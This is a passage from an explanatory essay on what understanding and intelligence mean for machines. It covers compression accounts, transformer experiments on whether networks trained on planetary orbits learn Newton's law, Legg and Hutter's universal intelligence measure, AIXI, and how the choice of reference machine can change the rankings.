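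Thórisson and colleagues also built an agent, AERA, that learned to take part in interviews by watching people. It picked up complex grammar, turn-taking and the gestures that go with words like "that", none of which its designers had given it. This is impressive, but taking part in an interview mainly shows that the agent can achieve goals, and their own theory requires more than that for understanding.

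### Grasping how things hang together

Philosophers have usually started by distinguishing understanding from knowledge. A pupil may know that there are two high tides a day, that the highest ones come near the new and full moon, and that the Mediterranean has hardly any tide, without seeing how these facts are connected. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding requires grasping the explanatory and other connections within a large body of information. The pragmatic theory covers much of this, since it includes relations as well as elements.

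"Grasping" is a metaphor for something that minds do, so this account is circular as a definition of mind unless somebody replaces the word. The usual remedy is to treat grasping as an ability. Stephen Grimm, for example, connects it with being able to anticipate how a change in one thing would affect another. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks that much of the recent philosophical literature has converged on abilities, and gives a version meant to cover machines. An agent understands a property of some target when four conditions hold:

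- it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
- the model tracks the property without memorising it;
- there are suitable principles connecting the terms of the model to those of the target;
- the agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

A child who can tell unfamiliar cats from unfamiliar dogs meets these conditions, and so does an athlete who reliably catches a ball, even if neither can explain how they do it.

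Freeborn presents this definition as an explication and deliberately leaves some things out. The definition doesn't require knowledge of causes, and it ignores the psychological side of understanding, such as the feeling of suddenly seeing how something works. A man whose father has died may say that only his sister understands him. He probably means that she knows what it is like, not that she can predict his behaviour or make plans about him. Thórisson and Kremelberg likewise put consciousness outside their scope. These omissions allow the definitions to be applied to machines, but they also make them narrower than the ordinary concept of understanding.

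Judging understanding by completeness and accuracy also overlooks how scientists use simplified models. The philosopher Catherine Elgin has argued that understanding often depends on models that everyone knows to be false, such as a gas made of particles that take up no room. Teachers often explain the tides by imagining an Earth completely covered by ocean. A simulation with every bay and headland would be more accurate and complete, but it would make it harder to see why there are two high tides. The pragmatic theory partly addresses this by requiring accuracy only for the relevant elements, but it doesn't determine which elements are relevant.

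### Understanding as compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has argued that to understand something is to compress it. On this view, the details worth keeping are those that shorten the description. Schmidhuber's drive for compression progress is a drive to understand in this sense.

Freeborn states the idea with a standard method called minimum description length. A learner with data D looks for the hypothesis H that minimises

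L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data only if this total is smaller than L(D), the length of the data written out in full.

Suppose a harbour master records the water level every hour for a year, using 10 bits for each of the 8,760 readings, or 87,600 bits in all. A formula for the tides might take 2,000 bits to state and predict each reading closely enough that correcting it takes only 4 bits. The total is 2,000 + 35,040 = 37,040 bits, less than half the original. A lookup table that lists the readings needs no corrections but takes 87,600 bits itself, so it compresses nothing. After a second year the table is twice as long, while the formula still takes 2,000 bits. For Freeborn, memorising differs from understanding in that the size of a memoriser's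 model grows with the amount of data, not with the complexity of the pattern.

This account isn't circular, because the length of a program has nothing to do with minds, but it counts too many things as understanding. An ordinary program for shrinking files can compress the harbour master's records but can't answer any question about the tides. Freeborn therefore treats compression as necessary but not sufficient. The regularities also have to persist in new data from the same target. An image classifier may compress its training pictures by learning to recognise cows by the grass behind them, but it then fails with a cow on a beach. The brass machine's waves do persist for years, but they leave out the causes of the tides. If understanding the tides includes knowing what produces them, compressing one harbour's records is not enough.

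Compressing a wider range of phenomena comes closer to understanding. Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe had accurate records of where the planets had been and could estimate positions between them. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton showed that the ellipses follow from a force that weakens with the square of distance, and Carl Friedrich Gauss showed how such a force can arise from a field that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space. Kepler's ellipses already described a single planet's orbit very well, so Newton's advantage is hard to see in forecasts of that orbit. It is much clearer with the tides, which Newton's law of gravity explains and the ellipses don't cover.

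### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that can predict planets' positions, as Kepler could, also learns Newton's laws. They used those laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. It had 109 million adjustable parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, the units of data in the sequences.

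The network's predictions were very accurate on solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a small amount of data for a new task. They reasoned that a system that has learned Newtonian mechanics should use it when generalising from a few examples, as a physicist would. In one test they made 100 small datasets, each with answers given by a simple function of the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

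They also tested how well it could predict the force of gravity. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force depends on only one of the two masses and not on distance. The tests were fair in at least one respect, because a simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses led to Newton's law in all five samples.

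Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb. Their results for the board game Othello show how such rules can be enough for prediction. Networks trained on records of games chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it recovered only enough to determine the legal moves, and often put pieces on the wrong squares in ways that left those moves unchanged.

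### Did the network know the law after all?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning had destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted a simple linear formula to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The same kind of formula applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's own computation. They also extracted an equation that contained the correct inverse-square term, along with some terms that don't belong in the law.

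They blame the narrowness of the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The network could do well on that data by relying on constants, and it stopped tracking speed and distance. This complaint is reasonable for the test on our solar system, which has only one sun, but less convincing for the five wrong formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew the star masses for that test from a wide range.

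Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues examined networks that had failed to learn to predict simulated supernovae. Linear readings of the energy from these networks were off by about 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, but only because the networks learned to estimate the energy during the test.

A linear reading has its own weakness, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use to predict anything. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. Liu and colleagues found that the original network represented space poorly, because Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to make the network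 robust, and simplified the problem to one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They then varied how many past positions the network received and measured how well they could read different quantities from its activity.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |

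Given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have. Given only two, it had to work out the force, because two positions are too few to fit an ellipse but do give the planet's location and approximate velocity. The force was still fairly easy to read from the ellipse-fitting network, with an R² of about 0.9. Internò and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91, which is an R² of about 0.83, so their result doesn't show that their network was using Newton's law. It could equally have been fitting curves from which the force can be roughly worked out.

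The more Newtonian network also predicted less accurately, because small errors in position affect a force calculated from two points more than an ellipse fitted to a hundred. Ranking the two networks by their predictions would therefore have put them in the wrong order for an understanding of forces. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. They speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data.

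Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) have since found some support for it in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They gave a network positions relative to the star and trained it to track how each body changes over time. After fine-tuning, this network predicted forces better than all their other designs. The directions of its predicted forces agreed with the true ones at 0.544, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.337 for a plain network. Another design had less than half this network's error on ordinary forecasts, but this network did best on very elongated orbits and on much longer forecasts. The force results come from a single training run, so the evidence is modest.

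Accurate prediction in familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence that a system understands causes, though it can be evidence of other kinds of understanding. By Freeborn's standard, the ellipse-fitting network understood the shape of orbits, which Brahe did not. Accurate prediction is better evidence of causal understanding in cases where the rival models make different predictions, such as the bay with the new barrier.

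These cases also matter for what it means to *seek* understanding. Under Bayes' rule, two hypotheses that give the same probability to every observation keep the same relative weights, so watching a single planet orbit would never favour Newton over Kepler. An agent that sought information gain would have a reason to look elsewhere, such as at a comet passing close to Jupiter, whose gravity pulls the comet off its ellipse. A network trained only to predict the next position in the data it receives has no such reason, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, such a network predicted better by staying with ellipses.

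## How does Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence work?

Legg and Hutter start from the informal definition that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it, phrase by phrase, into a formula that gives each agent a single number, its universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon). To do this, they have to specify how an agent and an environment interact, what counts as success, which environments to include, and how much weight each environment gets.

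### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Actions and observations come from finite lists of symbols, and each reward is a number between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter's example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the guesses are its actions. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

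With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads come up a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up with probability 0.64 and one head with probability 0.32, so a player who always guesses one earns on average half as much as a player who always guesses two. An intelligent player would keep count and change the guess once the coins seemed biased enough.

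Legg and Hutter identify the agent with its policy, π, which can involve chance. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. They assume nothing about how either works inside, so π could be a program, a function that no program can compute, or a person pressing keys.

The goal is part of the environment, so rewarding wrong guesses about the same coins would create a different environment. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to discover what earns reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a low score may mean the agent was bad at the task, or only that it was slow to learn what the task was, a drawback familiar from research on animals.

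### Adding up the rewards

An agent's success in an environment should depend on its total reward, but the total depends on when we stop counting. Suppose a steady agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. An explorer spends its first 80 cycles trying things out, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the steady agent leads by 90 to 36. The two are tied after 640 cycles, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

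The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by multiplying a reward i cycles ahead by γ^i, where γ is below 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when ten cycles away and about 0.004 when a hundred away. An agent judged this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this kind of discounting for a universal measure because, whatever horizon we choose, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

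Their solution is to let each environment determine when rewards arrive, and to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's value in an environment, V(μ,π), is then its expected total reward, with no discounting. The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it can pay out a dollar a round forever. We could fix this by paying half a dollar for a right guess in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. With fair coins, V would be 1/2 for a player who always guesses one and 1/4 for a player who always guesses two. But there would be little time to learn about a bias, since half the prize money would go in the first round. We could instead pay one cent per right guess and stop after 100 rounds, which would reward patience. Legg and Hutter's set of environments includes both versions separately.

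Without some restriction, V may not exist. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), which also allows negative rewards, gives the example of an environment that gives rewards of 1 and −1 alternately forever. The running total never converges, so no agent has a value there. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a different problem, in which an agent that works for n days in a row can then take n² days of holiday, and gets rewards only on holiday. If the agent lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. If it lives forever, working one more day first always allows a longer holiday, so it never stops working and never gets any reward.

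Critics object that the limit of 1 is unrealistic, since nothing in the real world enforces it. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe doesn't contain rewards for particular agents. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, just as pain is an interpretation of touching a hot stove. A more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards, and the limit would be a rule for that system. They include the goal system in the environment for simplicity. They don't put it under the agent's control, because the agent could then give itself the maximum reward.

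This answers the objection, but the limit also allows environments whose total reward never exceeds 0.01. Such an environment will hardly affect any agent's score, however much skill it requires.

### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment that meets the limit on rewards and that a computer could simulate. They want the range to be as wide as possible because they think most AI systems lacked flexibility. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if someone changed the rules, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

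An environment's probabilities have to be computable, but its outcomes can be unpredictable. The Two Coins Game qualifies because a very short program can calculate the probabilities of a fair coin's tosses, though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter exclude environments whose probabilities aren't computable because most rules for assigning probabilities have no finite description. Nobody could use a computer to test an agent in such an environment, and most of these environments would have little structure for the agent to learn.

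The real world might turn out to be one of the excluded, incomputable environments. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is incomputable. Quantum computers may be faster at some problems, but an ordinary computer with enough time can compute anything they can. If physicists did find an incomputable process, the discovery would probably lead to a broader model of computation, and someone could base the definition on that model instead. Even without a new definition, a computable approximation to the world would be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that did well in computable environments would probably do well here.

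Legg and Hutter also co-wrote a recent Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The report describes the assumption as widely accepted but "not entirely undisputed", and mentions Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics. The reply about approximation is the most useful of the three because it could still hold if such physics were discovered, provided the incomputable part had little effect on agents' observations and rewards.

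### Why simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so if they all had the same weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter instead choose the weights by considering what the agent has seen. The agent has seen only a limited history, and many different environments are consistent with that history.

Number puzzles in IQ tests have the same problem. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because they use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent, and that a measure of intelligence should reward agents for it on average.

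Favoring the simplest hypothesis can only work on average, because the simplest hypothesis is sometimes wrong. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" If the player says yes, the player gets the note. If the player says no, the questioner keeps it. After a dozen notes, any sensible player will be saying yes every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Yes is still the more intelligent answer, because a dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but only by luck.

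Legg and Hutter reward the intelligent answer by giving each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. They measure K with a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1.

We can check this with the notes. Suppose each note is worth 1/20 of the total reward, a sensible player always says yes, and a lucky one says no only to the thirteenth note. In the version of the game without a gun, the sensible player earns 1 and the lucky player earns 0.95. In the version with the gun, the sensible player earns 0.6 before dying and the lucky player still earns 0.95. If the two versions had equal weight, the lucky player would win by 1.9 to 1.6. But the program for the version with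 the gun has to include an exception and the number 13. If this makes it even three bits longer, that version has an eighth of the weight of the version without the gun, and the sensible player wins.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by the complexity of the environment, not of its solution, because Occam's razor is about which hypothesis to believe, and a hypothesis describes the whole environment. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, and they add that a very complex environment would be easy if it always gave the maximum reward. Giving extra weight to difficult environments may seem more natural, since people often think of intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity, but it would favour the lucky player. "Say yes except to the thirteenth note" is a more complex policy than "always say yes", so the game with the gun is the more difficult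 one, and giving it extra weight would reward a player for refusing money for no reason.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they complain that people mean very different things by "simple". Kolmogorov complexity gives the word a precise meaning once someone has chosen a reference machine on which to measure program lengths, but it gives us no reason to expect the world to be simple.

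Arithmetic partly justifies giving very little weight to extremely complex environments. Only finitely many environments have programs shorter than any given length, so if the weights have a finite total, the environments beyond some length must together share a very small part of it, however we assign the weights. But this argument doesn't require the weights to halve with each extra bit of program length. Legg and Hutter chose that rate based on their view of what an intelligent agent should expect.

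### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the range. In words, take each computable environment, work out the total reward that the agent can expect there, multiply it by a weight that halves with every bit of the environment's complexity, and add up the results. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives much the same reading: the score is the sum of how well the agent does everywhere, with simpler environments counting more.

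Legg and Hutter (2006) point out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the sum Υ also equals the agent's value in one large mixed environment. This is like drawing an environment at random, with probability 2^(−K(μ)) for each environment μ, and having the agent act in it without knowing which one it is. Υ is the agent's expected reward before the draw.

A toy case with three environments, whose complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, shows how the formula works. A specialist earns the maximum reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns some reward in all three.

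| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Weighted | Generalist's reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.125** | | **0.45** |

The specialist is five times as good as the generalist in the environment it was built for, but its total score is less than a third of the generalist's.

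A different specialist that earned 1 in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. Breadth raises an agent's score only because there are usually many environments to do well in, and success in simpler ones always counts more. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for this bias. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the rest.

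### How different agents rank

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment, but it is sometimes possible to argue that one agent must score higher than another. Legg and Hutter compare a series of agents this way, starting with one that acts at random. It gets some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. They expect it to have the lowest score of any agent that isn't trying to do badly.

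Deep Blue also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful anywhere else.

A very simple learning program outranks Deep Blue on this measure. The program keeps a table of observations and actions, with statistics on the reward that followed each pair. When it meets a familiar observation, it takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. It would play terrible chess, but it would pick up basic regularities in a great many environments where Deep Blue would pick up none. Legg and Hutter accept this result because they set out to measure general intelligence, though some readers may find it strange to call the program more intelligent than a machine that plays chess at Kasparov's level.

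The table learner still misses some easy patterns. Suppose an environment gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, and sends no informative observations. The best policy is to alternate, but the table learner has no record of its last action, so it can't learn this. A program that keeps statistics on the last two cycles can, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

Memory does not help an agent that considers only the next reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. The rewards shrink over time. Over the first two cycles, resting twice earns 3/64, while climbing and sliding earns 1/4. A short-sighted agent rests, apart from occasional random moves. A program that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards climbs, and it ranks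 above the others.

These comparisons are plausible but not proven for every case. A table that covers longer histories has more entries to fill, so it should learn more slowly. The simpler program might therefore do better in an environment that gives most of its reward early. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

Legg and Hutter also admit that they don't know how a human would score. A person should be able to spot and exploit the pattern in extremely simple environments, but performance in more complex ones is hard to predict, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and most computable environments produce nothing like that information. They suggest that people might not score very much higher than some machine learning algorithms, and that only experiments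 could tell.

Not knowing the human score would be a serious gap in a practical test, but researchers have still found the concept useful. Genewein and colleagues use it to explain what they mean by human-level AI, which roughly matches a median person on most cognitive tasks, and by superintelligence, which outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them. They only need intelligence to lie on a continuum, with a large gap between these two levels. They say that they don't use the score literally, and that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the range to tasks of present or future human interest. This would bring the score closer to the ordinary concept of intelligence, but it would lose the generality that Legg and Hutter wanted.

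### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It predicts and learns like the knowledge-seeking agents described earlier. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, and each environment μ starts with weight 2^(−K(μ)). In each cycle, AIXI considers every possible course of events, calculates the probability of each, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

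No agent can score higher than AIXI, because Υ is the reward an agent can expect in the mixed environment and AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises it. The only condition, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, is that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. AIXI marks the upper end of the scale, but nobody could build it because it is incomputable.

AIXI's perfect score is weak evidence that the measure is right, because the measure grew out of earlier work on AIXI. In that work, Hutter defined one policy as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward, calculated with AIXI's weights, is at least as high after every possible history. Universal intelligence was developed from that ranking. Someone who doubts that AIXI's way of choosing actions captures intelligence has the same reason to doubt the measure.

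AIXI also has the best average score without being the best in every environment. Hutter describes an agent whose first choice between two actions settles its whole future. In one environment the left-hand action leads to reward forever and the right-hand action to none, and in another the results are reversed. The agent can't tell which environment it is in, so either choice will be disastrous in one of them. Genewein and colleagues add that a more specialised learning system may outperform AIXI on any particular set of tests, although AIXI must eventually do better as the set grows broader. They also say that comparing AIXI with a trained language model is unfair unless AIXI receives the same training data, because it starts with no experience.

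In 2007 Legg and Hutter made a stronger claim, that AIXI's performance becomes optimal in any environment where this is possible for a general agent. Later results undermined this claim. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports Orseau's finding that in some computable environments AIXI never comes to act optimally, however long it has to learn. This happens because AIXI may not explore enough. It learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, so a mistaken belief about an untried action can last forever.

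Researchers can reduce the problem by adding exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the expected gap between such an agent and the best possible policy shrinks to zero in the long run, in every environment the agent considers possible.

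The same work gives an example in which this exploration is very expensive. Suppose a slot machine has 101 levers and the agent has 100 pulls. The first lever always pays 99 cents, one of the others always pays a dollar, and the rest pay nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, pulls the first lever every time and ends up only a dollar short of the most it could have won. An agent that uses Thompson sampling needs about 50 attempts on average to find the dollar lever, and loses about 50 dollars. Universal intelligence favours the first agent, which never finds out which lever pays a dollar. A knowledge-seeking agent would try the other levers until it knew.

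## How far does the universal score depend on arbitrary choices?

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula depend on the lengths of programs, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Calculating a score therefore requires choosing a reference machine, the universal computer that fixes the program lengths. A different choice would give different weights and therefore different scores.

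### Changing the reference machine

In 2007 Legg and Hutter gave the invariance theorem as a reason to think that the choice of universal machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can run a translator, a program that makes it imitate another universal machine. Putting the translator in front of a program written for the old machine lets the new machine run it, so an object's Kolmogorov complexity can't rise by more than the translator's length. A translator in the other direction limits how far it can fall. If both translators are 100 bits long, an object with a complexity of a million bits on one machine has a complexity between 999,900 and 1,000,100 bits on the other.

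The theorem is useful for long objects, but an agent's score depends mostly on simple environments, many of which have a complexity below 100 bits. The formula also turns bits into powers of two, so a shift of 100 bits can multiply an environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a guarantee that a score of 0.5 can't fall below 0.5 divided by 10^30 rules out very little.

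Changing complexities by even two bits can reverse a ranking. In the earlier toy case, the three environments had complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the generalist scored 0.45 to the specialist's 0.125. Suppose another reference machine gives the same environments complexities of 3, 2 and 1 bits.

| Environment | Old weight | New weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
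| A | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.3, although neither behaves differently. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines can change how agents rank in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as both machines were simple.

Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. When a universal predictor guesses the next bit of a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors, which matters little in a long sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves something similar for a predictor that learns from data weighted by one machine and then faces data weighted by another. Its guarantee keeps the same form, with constants that depend only on the two machines, not on how long it predicts.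 These constants can be large, since one of them quadruples with each bit of difference between the machines. But evidence eventually corrects a bad start because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

### Rigged machines

A universal machine with a strong bias is easy to build. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million random bits. He defines a new machine that prints the string if its program is 0. If the program begins with 1, the new machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the old machine would. The new machine is still universal, and each of the old machine's programs is only one bit longer on it, but the complexity of the random string falls from about a million bits to one.

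The same trick would work for chess. If the program 0 described the chess environment, chess would have a weight of 1/2 and all other environments would share the other half. Deep Blue would score nearly half a point from chess alone and overtake the simple table learner that beat it on Legg and Hutter's account.

Hutter later helped to show how far such rigging can go. Leike and Hutter begin with what they call a dogmatic prior, a set of starting weights that makes AIXI obey any policy that a program can carry out, such as pressing the same button forever. They describe an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all computable environments while the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, it never gives any reward again. Some reference machine gives this environment about 99% of the weight and leaves 1% for the usual mixture. (Leike and Hutter count all the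 programs for an environment, not only the shortest, so a single environment can have nearly all the weight.)

An AIXI that uses this machine expects a reward of less than 0.01 from disobeying, because it is 99% sure of getting nothing and the most it could get otherwise is 1. It therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it obeys, the punishing environment and the usual mixture give the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged, and the AIXI stays just as sure that disobeying would be punished. In a game that rewards each correct guess of the next bit, it could keep following a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

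AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum on an ordinary measure. If the chosen policy is terrible, a dogmatic AIXI follows it for so long that the remaining rewards barely affect its score.

We could also keep AIXI the same and change the measure's weights so that AIXI scores badly. Suppose we work out AIXI's first action and describe an environment that never gives any reward after that action but gives the maximum reward after any other first action. If we give this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

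Rigged weights can also raise an agent's score. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior again to find a measure on which the policy scores as close to the maximum as we like, even if the policy is to do nothing. With those weights, the best possible agent copies the policy for as long as the rewards matter, so the policy itself must score nearly as well.

For an agent with a fixed lifespan, a single machine can even make all policies equally good. Suppose the agent lives for 1,000 steps and has two actions, left and right. Every program on this machine begins with 1,000 bits that specify the steps at which the environment will swap left and right. All possible lists of swaps have equal weight, so the agent's choice at any step doesn't change the reward it can expect.

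These results all depend on a choice of weights. Pareto optimality needs no weights, but it can't rank agents, because every policy satisfies it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Earlier work had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. Suppose a second policy does better than the first in some environment. Then the two must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as the first policy does and nothing to an agent that doesn't. The second policy does worse there, so it isn't at least as good in every environment.

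Given enough weight, the same kind of environment can reverse the ranking of any two agents that would ever act differently. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a convention among theorists in this field of proving only results that are true for every universal machine. Under that convention, no such ranking would count as a result. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective" and conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine.

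An agent can be judged by whether its expected reward eventually comes close to the best available from its current position, a standard that does not depend on the choice of machine. AIXI needs added exploration to meet this standard, which means taking actions that it knows are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. Unfortunately, an agent can also meet the standard by entering a trap where its actions make no difference, because every action is then equally good.

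### The search for a natural machine

These machines are contrived to cause problems, so the obvious reply is to use a natural one. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's number of internal states and symbols. There is a little evidence that using a natural machine works. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness call the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They tried one machine, based on a tiny programming language called BF, and found that it ranked agents sensibly. Minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. They describe this as a single data point, and variants of one language are a narrow sample of the possible machines.

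Müller tried to define naturalness mathematically. His biased machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate it. He therefore imagined a random walk in which each universal machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

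Müller proved that the walk never settles. Along an endless chain of machines, each machine is more likely than the one before it to turn into the next, so the walk can follow the chain forever and never come back. He compares these machines to a computer virus, because each one imitates many slightly altered copies of itself. The walk does settle when it is restricted to certain sets of machines, but somebody has to choose the set.

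Müller also gives a reason to expect every similar attempt to fail. Suppose we record the state of a gas as a string of bits. We could list the positions of the particles before their velocities or the other way round, and each convention would give every state a different string. Switching conventions only renames the states and doesn't change which machines can imitate which. We therefore can't use facts about imitation to single out one convention as natural. The reversal in the toy case was a renaming of this kind, since it swapped the labels of the simplest and most complex environments.

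*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is more hopeful. It shows that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how to encode other machines as input, and argues that it is easier to defend an encoding as natural than to defend a machine as natural. That may be true intuitively, but Müller's gas example shows that several encodings can look equally natural.

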